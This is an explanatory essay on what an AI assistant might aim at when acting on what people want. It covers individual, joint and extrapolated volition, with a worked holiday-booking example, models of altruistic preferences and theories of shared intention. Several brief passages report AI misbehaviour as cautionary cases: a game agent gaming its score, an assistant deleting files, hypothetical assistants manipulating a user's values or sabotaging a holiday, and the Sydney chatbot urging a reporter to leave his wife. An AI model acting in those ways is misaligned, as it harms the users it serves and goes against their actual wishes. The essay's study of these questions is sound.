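# Individual, joint and extrapolated volition: three things an AI helper might aim at when it acts on what people want

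## What could "doing what people want" mean for a helper?

An AI system that acts on what people want might aim at individual volition (what one person wants), joint volition (what that person and others want together), or extrapolated volition (what they would want together if they knew more and had thought for longer). The three coincide on most small errands, but they differ when people disagree or when somebody lacks a fact that would have changed their mind. The best-known proposal in the area, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), applies the third aim to everyone alive, so that a very capable AI would act on whatever humanity would agree on wanting after learning and thinking more.

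A helper here is anyone or anything that acts for others based on what they want. Examples include a good secretary and an AI agent that answers a person's email, phones a restaurant or books a holiday.

### A request and the want behind it

A helper starts from a request, which is what someone says or chooses, taken literally. A want lies behind the request, but the two can differ even in ordinary cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The desktop is now clean, but the user didn't want the files deleted and would have said so at once if the assistant had asked.

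Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the same failure with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In a similar case, a software agent trained to get a high score in the racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel reports that technical researchers broadly agree that they do not want machines this literal. It is less clear what they should want instead. An agent could follow the intentions a person expresses, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. It could also serve the person's interests, or some set of moral values, rather than what the person wants. The further the agent moves from the literal words, the more it has to judge for itself. For instance, it can never determine what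 someone prefers from their behaviour alone, because many different goals would make the same behaviour sensible.

Suppose a friend asks for orange juice. There is none in the refrigerator, but there is lemonade, so a sensible helper brings that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, uses this as its simplest case of extrapolation, which means working out what someone would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-knowledge. Unlike the user with the messy desktop, who needs no new information to reject the deletion, the friend wants orange juice because they believe there is some. The helper is acting on what the friend would want if they knew there was none.

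### Two questions and four answers

Like most discussions of the gap between requests and wants, Gabriel's deals mainly with one person and one agent. Arbital adds a second juice case, in which two people ask for juice and the helper can carry only one kind. It should bring a safe kind that both of them like, if there is one. If there isn't, it should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin over who gets their way. The helper has to find something that counts as what both people want, because neither person's own want settles what to bring.

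"Do what people want" leaves two questions open: whether the helper should act on what one person wants or what several people want together, and whether it should act on what they want now or what they would want after extrapolation. The questions are independent, so there are four possible answers.

| | As they now are | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | *Individual volition*: what the person wants behind the words of the request | *Individual extrapolated wish*: what that person would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-knowledge |
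| **Several people together** | *Joint volition*: what they want together, or would settle on as theirs | *Joint extrapolation*: what they would want together after such changes, including what they would learn from each other |

The three main targets are individual volition, joint volition and joint extrapolation. Individual extrapolated volition, meaning what one person would want with the facts in hand, is better seen as a step toward joint extrapolation, because a helper can hardly work out what two people would want together without some idea of what each would want. But it is also discussed on its own, for example as Gabriel's "informed preferences". According to GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the proposal, people often say "CEV" when they mean only the wishes of one idealized person, although the full idea also concerns everybody else.

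Yudkowsky (2004) introduced most of this vocabulary in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, while asking what purpose to give an enormously powerful AI. He distinguishes a person's decision from their volition, and an individual's volition from humanity's. His phrase "had grown up farther together" adds the idea that people's wishes change through contact with others. He compares giving each person their own extrapolated wish with extrapolating everyone's wishes together, and treats a person's present decision mainly as the starting point for extrapolation, so he does not divide the possibilities into the three targets.

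In that essay, Yudkowsky uses "volition" in a sense that already includes some extrapolation, which can confuse readers who have the table's definitions in mind. In his example, Fred asks for a box that he wrongly thinks contains a diamond, and Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, which does contain it. By the table's definitions that is an individual extrapolated wish, since Fred would have to learn something before asking for box B. Yudkowsky acknowledges this step, but remarks that the informed Fred is so close to the real one that people skip it and simply say that Fred wants box B. The line between the two columns is therefore a matter of degree. A rough test is whether the person would agree to the helper's plan as soon as they heard it, without learning anything new about the world or themselves. The desktop user's wish to keep the files passes this test, while the lemonade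 example narrowly fails.

Some people also advocate joint volition on a large scale. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* describes a reply to Yudkowsky by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who would combine humanity's present goals and beliefs without extrapolating them. Goertzel thinks extrapolation distorts volition. Nearly everyone has inconsistent wishes, so a person could develop in many directions, and somebody would have to choose among the resulting versions of that person.

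Some people would not use the table at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the preferences of the user, the developer and humanity as targets. It proposes that AI systems meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. On that view, a travel agent has duties it could not discover however much it learned about what the travellers want. This may well be right, but an assistant with a well-negotiated role still needs to know what the travellers want in order to pick a destination.

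### A week away for Ann and Ben

Ann asks her assistant to book a week away for herself and Ben, and there are four trips to choose from. Ann loves beaches, Ben loves walking in the hills, both would enjoy the city, and neither thinks much of the lake. They don't know that a heatwave is about to hit the city, or that the lake has both beaches and trails. The table scores each trip from 0 to 10 for each person, first as they see it now and then as they would see it if they knew those facts. The scores cover only how the week would go for that person, and leave out anything they would feel about the other having a bad time.

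| Trip | Ann, now | Ben, now | Ann, informed | Ben, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Mountains | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| City | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Lake | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

All four trips satisfy the request. An assistant that went by the words alone could send Ann to the mountains, which she would hate, and truthfully report that it had done what she asked.

If the assistant aims at Ann's individual volition, it books Coast, which she scores 10, against 7 for City. Coast is still her favourite once she has the facts, by 9 to 8 over Lake. If the assistant aims at the joint volition, it books City, which comes first on all the obvious ways of combining two people's scores. City has the highest total (14, against 12 for Coast and for Mountains and 9 for Lake), and it does best by whichever person is less happy, since nobody scores it below 7. It also comes first when the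 scores are multiplied, with 49 against 20 for each of the others. Once both people have the facts, Lake comes first on all these methods, with a total of 16 and nobody below 8. In other cases the methods give different results, and the helper has to choose between them.

The informed scores are the right ones for judging what each booking gives Ann and Ben, because they reflect the week the two will actually have, including a heatwave that arrives whether or not anybody knew about it.

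| The assistant aims at | It books | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's individual volition | Coast | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Ann's extrapolated wish | Coast | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| The joint volition | City | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The joint extrapolation | Lake | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Surprisingly, the assistant that considered both travellers booked City, which has the lowest total in the table, and so did worse than the assistant that ignored Ben. Compared with the coast, City leaves Ben one point better off and Ann six points worse off. Considering more people doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Supplying the facts while considering only Ann doesn't help either, since she still goes to the coast. Lake ranks first only when the assistant both considers Ben and supplies the facts.

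Lake is also nobody's first choice. With all the facts, Ann still prefers Coast and Ben still prefers Mountains, so an assistant that looked for an overlap between their informed favourites would find none. To find Lake, it needs to know how each of them rates the other options.

An assistant can care about Ben to different degrees. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared assistant's task as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of its users' scores, within whatever rules apply. Suppose Ann's weight is *w* and Ben's is 1 − *w*. On the uninformed scores, Coast beats City if 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 7, which requires *w* to be above 0.625. On the informed scores, Coast beats Lake if 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 8, which requires *w* to be above about 0.86. An assistant that favours Ann by, say, three to one would therefore book Coast on the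 uninformed scores and Lake on the informed ones. When a better compromise is available, the assistant can choose it while giving Ben less weight.

Real assistants do not see a table of scores, so they have to find out what people prefer. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this on 650 group trips, with language models playing the travellers. The simulated travellers kept their preferences to themselves until the agent asked or proposed a plan that went against a strong preference. More than three quarters of the trips contained at least one conflict. The best of the nine agents recovered 64% of the preferences, and none of the others recovered more than 31%. For each traveller, the benchmark records what they originally prefer, what the agent believes they prefer, and what they accept after compromise. The first is close to individual volition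 and the last is a step towards joint volition. The benchmark does not record extrapolated volition, such as what a traveller would want after hearing about a heatwave.

Cheng and colleagues also score fairness, by dividing the worst-served traveller's result by the best-served traveller's. City would score a perfect 100 both before the heatwave and during it, when Ann and Ben are equally miserable. The fairness score makes sense only alongside a figure for how well the group does overall, which the benchmark reports separately.

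### When nobody is checking

If Ann approves every booking, a poorly chosen target does limited damage. When the assistant suggests the coast, Ann remembers that Ben can't stand it and asks for something else, so she takes his wishes into account even if the assistant doesn't. But if the assistant books and pays while she is asleep, its target determines where she and Ben spend the week.

Gabriel argued in 2020 that people may be unable to give continuous direction to systems that work faster than they do, so such systems will need to decide well by default, including in situations nobody foresaw. A vague instruction such as "Book us a week away" leaves out nearly every detail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* now expects models that act as agents to fill in such details on their own, while taking care over side effects in the real world.

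AI assistants currently tend to be set up to serve one person. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual training format has a single slot for "the user", so when several people write to an assistant, the software combines their messages as if one person had sent them. They tested 26 models on conflicting requests from people of different rank, and nearly all of them followed instructions less accurately than when the requests agreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol from about 94% to 87%. The test only measures whether a model follows a ranking set in advance, which a model could do perfectly without being able to work out what two equals, like Ann and Ben, want together. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model with no rule for settling conflicts may side with whoever words their request more forcefully, so Ben could miss out on the mountains if he asks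 more politely than Ann.

Helpers should not always aim at the joint volition. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) looks at agents that telephone other people on a customer's behalf, to dispute a bill or cancel a subscription, and argues that such an agent must stay loyal to the customer. Many tests of helpfulness would instead give it credit for pleasing the person it calls. A phone company's billing staff also want things, but the customer did not send the agent to serve them. Group travel could work in the same way, with a separate agent for each traveller. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) simulates planning discussions of this kind, with AI agents standing in for the travellers. Each agent can then argue only for its own traveller, and the joint volition is worked out in the discussion.

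Developers have started to write down whom their assistants serve. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists the "principals" of its model Claude as Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model, and the end users, whom Claude should treat "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That phrase suggests serving people as they are now. The list includes Ann, who typed the request, but not Ben, although half the holiday is his.

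## Which of a person's wants count as their own?

Ann's scores for the four trips cover only how the week would go for her. She probably also wants Ben to enjoy himself and the two of them to spend time together. An assistant that acts on what Ann wants has to decide whether to count these wants in her score, and the decision can change which trip it books.

### Wanting something for Ben, and wanting it with him

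An own-stake want is about a person's own life or share, like Ann's wish to lie on a beach. An other-regarding want is about how someone else fares or what they do, like her wish that Ben have a good week. Both wants are Ann's own. She can wish Ben well without telling him, she decides how much his week matters compared with the beach, and he might not care what she wishes for him. For the two of them to want City together, something must also be true of Ben, so Ann's goodwill isn't enough.

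Ann's concern for Ben can even lead her to want something he doesn't. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) distinguish altruism that respects the other person's preferences from paternalistic altruism, which is concern for what happens to someone regardless of what they prefer. If Ann wants Ben at the coast because she thinks sea air would be good for his chest, she cares about him but disagrees with him about where he should go.

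A want to do something with someone is partly about oneself and partly about the other person. Suppose Ann wants to explore the old town with Ben. She has her own stake in this, because she would enjoy it more in company, but she also wants Ben to do something, and he might prefer to wander off alone. The assistant can count her pleasure in his company as part of her own week, but it can't treat his coming along as settled just because she wants it.

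### When each cares about the other

The simplest way to put concern into the numbers is to add some of Ben's satisfaction to Ann's. *Taking into account another’s preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this in both directions. Let U₁ be Ann's own-stake score for a trip and V₁ be Ben's, and let U and V be how much each of them wants it all told, with their concern for the other included:

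U = U₁ + aV

V = V₁ + bU

Here *a* is the weight Ann gives to Ben's satisfaction, and *b* is the weight he gives to hers. The model assumes that a point means the same for both of them. The equations are circular, because Ann is pleased that Ben is pleased that she is pleased. Putting the second into the first gives U = U₁ + aV₁ + abU, and collecting the U terms gives

U = (U₁ + aV₁) / (1 − ab)

The same steps give V = (V₁ + bU₁) / (1 − ab).

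Suppose first that Ben cares only about his own week, so *b* is 0. Ann's all-in score is then 10 + 2*a* for Coast and 7 + 7*a* for City, so she prefers City when *a* is above 0.6. In that case, an assistant serving Ann alone should book City, because that is what she wants. It should book Coast only if she cares less about Ben, with *a* below 0.6.

Ben's concern for Ann doesn't change how she ranks the trips, because it appears only in the factor 1/(1 − ab), which multiplies her score for every trip by the same amount. With *a* at 0.7, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 increases City's score from 11.9 to 18.3 and Coast's from 11.4 to 17.5, so City stays ahead. Commenters on the post pointed out that Ann could instead care only about Ben's own-stake score, which removes the circularity without changing her ranking. One of them still preferred the circular version because happiness, in their view,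 really is greater when people share it. That extra happiness could matter when comparing a week together with a week apart.

The product *ab* has to be below 1. The factor 1/(1 − ab) is the sum of the series 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, with one term for each time the pleasure travels from Ann to Ben and back. If *ab* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total is finite. At exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and positive own-stake scores have no finite solution. Above 1, the formula still gives an answer, but the answer makes no sense. With both weights at 2, City scores −7 for each of them, and Lake scores −4.7 for Ann and −4.3 for Ben. Both would then prefer Lake to City, although each of them expects a worse week there and wishes the other well.

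One person can care a great deal about the other as long as the other cares very little in return. Weights of 50 and 0.01 are mathematically fine, though the partner who cares less would then nearly always get their way. For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to work out when such a system gives each person a definite set of preferences. Roughly, each person's own stake has to outweigh their concern for everyone else combined, once the units are suitably chosen. If three friends all give the same weight to each of the other two, that weight has to be below one half.

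Mutual concern can also leave a helper with no preference to act on. Simon and colleagues consider two people who each give all their weight to the other's satisfaction and none to their own stake. The equations then reduce to U = V and V = U, which any number satisfies. A couple who keep asking each other what they want to do have this problem. The LessWrong post suggests that each say what they would want if they ignored the other. If one slightly prefers burgers to Italian food and much prefers either to sandwiches at home, and the other mildly prefers them in the opposite order, they can settle on Italian.

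Two people who care about each other still have separate wants. With both weights at 0.7, Ann and Ben both put City first, but Ann puts Coast second and Ben puts Mountains second. Simon and colleagues show that, in their version of the model, even strongly altruistic people never have identical scores if their own-stake preferences differ.

### Counting Ben's week twice

Now suppose the assistant is booking for both of them, with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0. It asks them both how much they want each trip, all things considered, and adds up the answers.

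| Trip | Ann, own stake | Ben, own stake | Total | Ann, all-in | Ben, all-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11.4 | 2 | 13.4 |
| Mountains | 2 | 10 | 12 | 9.0 | 10 | 19.0 |
| City | 7 | 7 | 14 | 11.9 | 7 | 18.9 |
| Lake | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

On the all-in scores, Mountains wins by a tenth of a point, although Ann prefers both City and Coast to it even after taking Ben's feelings into account. She would choose Mountains herself only if *a* exceeded 1.67. The assistant counted Ben's week once when it asked Ben and another 0.7 times when it asked Ann, but it counted Ann's week only once.

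For any weights with *ab* below 1, adding all-in scores ranks the trips by (1 + b)U₁ + (1 + a)V₁. Each person's week gets extra weight equal to the other's concern for them. If Ann and Ben care equally about each other, the extra weights are equal and City wins again. If they don't, the more generous person's week counts for less, and Ann would do better to tell the assistant that she doesn't care about Ben at all.

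Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example that shows the mistake without assuming that welfare should be added up. One option gives two people welfare of 2 and 7, and the other gives them 6 and 2. Any rule that treats the two people alike and prefers more welfare to less has to choose the first, since swapping the two people's places turns it into 7 and 2, which is better than 6 and 2. But if the second person also cares about the first at a weight of 0.5, and that concern is included in the second person's score, adding the two scores favours the second option by 11 to 10. Ng answers the objection that a person who is loved should count for more by arguing that laws against parental neglect are meant to make parents give a child's welfare its full weight, and shouldn't go on to make the child matter more than the parents.

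Spite works the same way, but with a negative *a*. If *a* were −0.5, the all-in totals would be 11 for Coast and 10.5 for City, and Ann would get her beach because she wanted Ben to have a bad time.

### The case for leaving these wants out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the most total satisfaction. Chang (2000) traces the argument in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant might support a law school's exclusion of black students because it improves his own chances, or because he holds black people in contempt. Only the second preference is external. If external preferences count, Dworkin argues, a person's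 prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect them, and the policy no longer treats everyone as equals. He would ignore all external preferences, including kind ones.

The economist John Harsanyi at first counted kind wishes for family and friends, but excluded people's moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice. He rejected the antisocial ones because utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. Harsanyi later excluded every external preference. Chang notes that giving hostile wishes less weight would not be enough, because a large enough majority could still outweigh a small minority. If twenty people on a coach tour would each be half a point happier without the one passenger they all dislike, and leaving him behind would make him 8 points less happy,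 then leaving him behind would produce a net gain of 2 points.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is a kind of undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to show, and Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarize his argument. But counting Ann's preference would literally be double counting, because she wants Ben to be satisfied as he sees it, and the assistant already has that from Ben. It wouldn't be double counting if she wanted him to have sea air that he doesn't want, or if the passengers wanted someone gone, because nobody else has reported those wants. Leaving them out would require some other reason, such as Harsanyi's point about goodwill or Ben's claim to decide about his own lungs.

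Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, makes a similar distinction for public projects. He argues that it is right to add up people's private valuations of a project if their concern for others respects those others' private preferences.

### What this throws away

Many people care more about how their children or partners are doing than about their own comfort, so a rule that ignores wants about other people can ignore most of what matters to them. Dworkin would also discount what people want for themselves when the want rests on a moral view, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who wouldn't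 perform for the money alone but loves to please an audience. Not counting her pleasure in pleasing others seems to imply that she shouldn't sing.

Chang's remedy is to count moral and altruistic convictions when they shape what people want for their own lives, but not when they concern how others should live. If Ann refuses to fly because of the climate, the assistant should look for trains. If she also wants Ben never to fly, the assistant shouldn't count that wish against his trips.

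Some concern for others also affects a person's own happiness. Ng distinguishes "minding", where someone else's fortunes make you happier or sadder, from "concerning", where you would give up some of your own happiness for theirs. To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines a devil who offers you two buttons. One gives you perfect bliss and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you very slightly less bliss and everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't affect your happiness, yet most people would press the second. Ng would leave this kind of concern out when adding up everyone's happiness, because the sum already includes the other people's. Ng would still count minding, because a mother's grief for her child is her own suffering, in addition to the child's.

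Suppose 0.3 of Ann's 0.7 comes from minding Ben's gloom at dinner, which would spoil her own evening, and the other 0.4 is pure concern for him. If only the 0.3 counts, City scores 16.1 and Mountains 15.0, so City wins again.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a similar line, starting from the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Generosity is a problem for this theory. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full so that your friend will take it, and you never regret it. You got the outcome you chose, but it would be odd to say you acted in your own interest. Some philosophers respond by counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, since a devoted fan surely benefits when the team wins.

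Heathwood separates two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who acts freely does what they most want. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood borrows a case from Justin Gosling, in which a man longing for a country walk goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed friend. The man wanted to visit his friend only in the first sense. The same ambiguity lets someone say, in an example from Derek Parfit, "I want us to do what you want us to do" while privately hoping for something else. Heathwood holds that satisfying a want makes a life go better only if it is a want of the second kind. Ben's week in the mountains is partly good for Ann if the thought of him on a ridge delights her, but not if she would go only out of duty. This is a problem for an assistant that learns from Ann's choices,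 because she might choose the same trip in either case.

The coach passengers really would enjoy the tour more without the man they dislike, and Ng's principle counts real feelings whatever causes them, so it gives a reason to leave him out. Ng allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may require ignoring many such feelings. Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile wants avoids the problem and seems safer for a shared assistant, since otherwise people could get their way by working up a dislike.

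Leaving out concern for others creates a harder problem when it overrides a preference everyone shares. Suppose Ann cares only about her own week, but Ben gives hers twice the weight of his, perhaps because she has had a terrible year. His all-in scores are 22 for Coast and 21 for City. Both of them prefer Coast, yet City still has the higher own-stake total, by 14 to 12. An assistant that booked City would block the gift Ben wants to make to Ann. Bergstrom was writing about public projects, where people can often make such gifts in money, but Ben can't transfer his enjoyment of a city break to Ann.

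Chang's theory can handle this case because it includes the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, it is the better one, and gives that principle priority over rules about which preferences to exclude. An assistant following the theory would check the all-in scores for agreement first, and use own-stake scores only where people still disagree. Ann and Ben would go to the coast in this last case and to the city in the earlier one, where Ben wanted the mountains and Ann didn't. How the assistant should combine the own-stake scores is a separate question. When it acts for Ann alone, it isn't adding anyone else's score to hers, so it has no reason to leave out any of her preferences. If she wants to spend her holiday making Ben happy, that counts as her individual volition.

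### When Ann disagrees with herself

So far Ann's concern for Ben has been a fixed number. In practice it might be 0.7 on Sunday, after he has cooked dinner, and 0.4 on Monday, after an argument. She would then prefer City on Sunday, when it scores 11.9 to Coast's 11.4, and Coast on Monday, when it scores 10.8 to City's 9.8.

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that plans for making AI do what people want usually overlook this sort of conflict. In their toy model, a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation rule that turns what the parts want into action. "What she wants" could then mean the output of that rule, what the separate parts want, or the output of a better rule, under which no part could be served more fully without serving another less. For Ann, the output of her current rule is whichever trip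 she picks tonight. Her separate parts want a beach, a happy Ben and perhaps a smaller bill, but those wants alone don't settle which trip to choose.

An assistant that follows the output will neglect any part of the person that the other parts usually outweigh. It may also find that the easiest way to please a person is to change them. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks for help with being more productive at work. The assistant works out that the person would get more done if they cared less about friends, family, sport and art, so it tries to make them care less.

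An assistant that goes by the parts runs the opposite risk of replacing the person's rule for combining them with its own. In another of their examples, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. After simulating years of the person's inner dialogue, the assistant concludes that they secretly want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The rough test for individual volition is whether the person would agree to the plan as soon as they heard it, and this assistant plainly goes beyond that. It has acted on a guess about what the person would come to want, including wants they might disown on reflection.

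A third approach is to train a model to represent the whole person, including their internal conflicts, and then give every part of it more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar worry that some parts would gain more from this than others. Ann's taste for sunshine might prevail over her wish to be a good partner only because it is easier to calculate. Appealing to her wants about her own wants doesn't settle the conflict, since those can conflict too. In 2023 they knew of no proposal that handled the problem satisfactorily and was precise enough to train a system on.

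Vagueness about which wants count as a person's own can easily excuse bad behaviour. Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, and Sydney's behaviour gave him one. Unless the developer has said how a system should handle such conflicts, almost anything it does will match something that somebody wanted.

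For a holiday booking the damage is smaller, because most of Ann's uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Whether her concern for Ben is 0.4 or 0.7, she wants both Coast and City more than Mountains or Lake. The assistant has to ask her only about Coast and City, and it should word the question neutrally, since "Do you want the beach?" appeals to her own tastes and "Do you want Ben to be miserable?" appeals to her concern for him.

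## When do two people want something together?

An assistant that knows how much Ann and Ben each want each trip, and hasn't counted Ben's week twice, still has to work out what they want together. Before they hear about the heatwave, their scores (Ann's first) are 10 and 2 for Coast, 7 and 7 for City, 4 and 5 for Lake, and 2 and 10 for Mountains. "They want to go to the city" could mean that their separate wants overlap there, that both would accept it as a compromise, or that they hold it as a shared plan, which each would call "ours".

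Overlap gives the assistant very little guidance. Ann and Ben agree on only one comparison, that City is better than Lake, which rules out Lake and leaves the other three trips open. Two people can also want the same thing without wanting it together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), you and I both intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if we know about each other's plans, it doesn't follow that we intend to visit it together. Two former spouses could both want to spend a week in the same city and still want to avoid each other.

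A compromise is more useful, since City scores only 3 points below each person's favourite. But what people will settle for depends on what happens if they refuse. If Ann gets a better alternative to travelling with Ben, the compromise may change even though her ratings of the four trips haven't.

Treating a joint want as a shared plan makes the most difference after the decision. Suppose Ann and Ben have settled on the city, and then Ben alone asks the assistant to switch both bookings to the mountains. If a joint want is only an overlap, his message shows that they no longer want the same thing. If it is a compromise, the assistant should look for a new one. But if the city is their shared plan, Ben may not be entitled to change it alone. Philosophers disagree about why he wouldn't be.

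### What makes a plan theirs

John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined dancers making exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, so Searle concluded that the difference lies in what they intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes several attempts to say what that intention consists of.

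Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), builds it out of ordinary individual intentions, using the example of two people travelling to Boston. For Ann and Ben, his conditions would be:

1. Ann intends that the two of them go to the city, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention. Ann can't be planning to take Ben there in the boot of her car.
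3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if the other does, and drop it if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Ann and Ben can meet these conditions for different reasons. She may want the museums and he may want the food, so the assistant doesn't need to find a shared motive. Their detailed plans don't have to match at the start either, but they must intend to make them match. In another of Bratman's examples, two people both intend to paint their house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't share an intention to paint it unless they are willing to reconcile these plans.

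One objection is that people can intend only what is up to them to settle. David Velleman pointed out that if Ann can settle where they both go, Ben seems to have no say, and if she can't, it is hard to see how she can intend that they both go. Bratman replies that Ann can be confident that Ben will keep to the plan if she does, so her intention helps to settle the matter without taking away his control. Velleman's own solution was for each person to intend the joint action on condition that the other intends it too. But two people who each think "I'll go if you will" could both stay at home without going against what they intend.

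Many critics also find Bratman's account circular, because Ann seems to need the idea of doing something together before she can intend that they do it. Bratman avoids this at the first step by using "travel together" so loosely that it covers two people who merely happen to be on the same plane. The other conditions are supposed to add the cooperation. But the critics doubt that people could respond to each other in the required way unless they already saw themselves as acting together.

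Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts instead from what people owe each other. Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta, unlike a passer-by, has the standing to demand that he explain himself or keep walking. If José wants to go home, he should get Marta's agreement first. Gilbert explains this with joint commitment. Two people become jointly committed to a goal when each openly expresses readiness to commit to it with the other, and they must then act, as far as they can, like a single person who has that goal. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they both understood that either could. For example, two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue may both understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits each of them.

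On Gilbert's account, Marta and José can together have a goal that neither has personally. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up on the bank, and José may be planning to complain about his knee for the same reason. Getting to the bank is still their goal, and it gives each of them a reason to keep walking. If Gilbert is right, the assistant could know everything Ann and Ben privately want and still not know their joint plan. It would also need to know what they had said to each other.

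The main complaint is that these obligations are too strong. Many philosophers think people can leave a joint activity without permission, at least if they give notice. Bratman imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand admirers who insist that they owe each other nothing but still coordinate well. Gilbert holds that the obligations exist even when one party has coerced the other or the two are doing something wicked. But she says they aren't moral obligations, and morality may require people to break them. Her critics reply that "joint commitment", which she treats as a basic notion, may only be a new name for the obligations it should explain.

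Searle thinks collective intentions can't be broken down into individual ones. His counterexample is a class of business-school graduates who have all learned that selfishness benefits humanity through the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by getting rich and believes the others are doing the same, but they aren't cooperating. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010), an essay first published in 1990, Searle therefore treats "we intend" as a basic kind of intention that exists in each participant's mind.

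On this view, however, someone can have a we-intention alone. I might think that we are pushing your stalled car when you are only leaning on it to stretch your calves. Critics object that the account leaves out the relation between people that makes an activity joint. An assistant faces the same problem when Ann writes "we want the city", because she may be sincere even if Ben has never heard of the idea.

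Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, argues that philosophers may not need to choose a single account of shared intention, because different accounts can be true of different people. Part of his argument is that people can make a theory true of themselves by trying to live by it. If Ann and Ben treat their plans as binding until both release each other, Gilbert's account may describe them well, but it may not fit another couple who treat every plan as open until the morning of departure.

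None of these accounts lets Ben move Ann's booking to the mountains, but they differ over what he may do with his own. If he and Ann are jointly committed, the assistant should ask her before cancelling his place. On Bratman's account, Ben's change of mind may end the shared intention. The assistant could then cancel his place and tell Ann promptly, unless he had promised her to go.

### Asking what "we" should do

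People settle on joint plans easily, but it is surprisingly hard to explain how if each person reasons only from their own preferences. In *Deciding Where to Meet for Dinner*, Bass considers Jack and Jill, who have agreed to have dinner together but forgot to say where and can't reach each other. Jack likes Alice's restaurant best, Jill likes Bennie's best, and both put Corrinne's second. Each would rather eat at Corrinne's with the other than at their own favourite alone, but would rather eat at their favourite alone than at Corrinne's alone.

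Jack and Jill should obviously both go to Corrinne's, but each has a decisive reason to go there only if the other will. Even if they know each other's preferences and know that both are rational, they can't work out whether the other will go. Each going to their own favourite is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by switching alone. Bass takes the difficulty of the puzzle as evidence that people don't reach agreements by reasoning separately in this way.

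Game theorists have a simpler version called Hi-Lo. Two players choose "high" or "low" without talking. If both choose high they get 2 each, if both choose low they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Nearly anyone can see that they should choose high, but under standard game theory each player should only match what the other will do, and they also match if both choose low. Gold's handbook chapter recounts how Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning in response to games like this. In Bacharach's definition, people reason as a team when they work out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members and then do their own part in it. A player who asks "what should we do?" sees at once that the best combination is for both to choose high.

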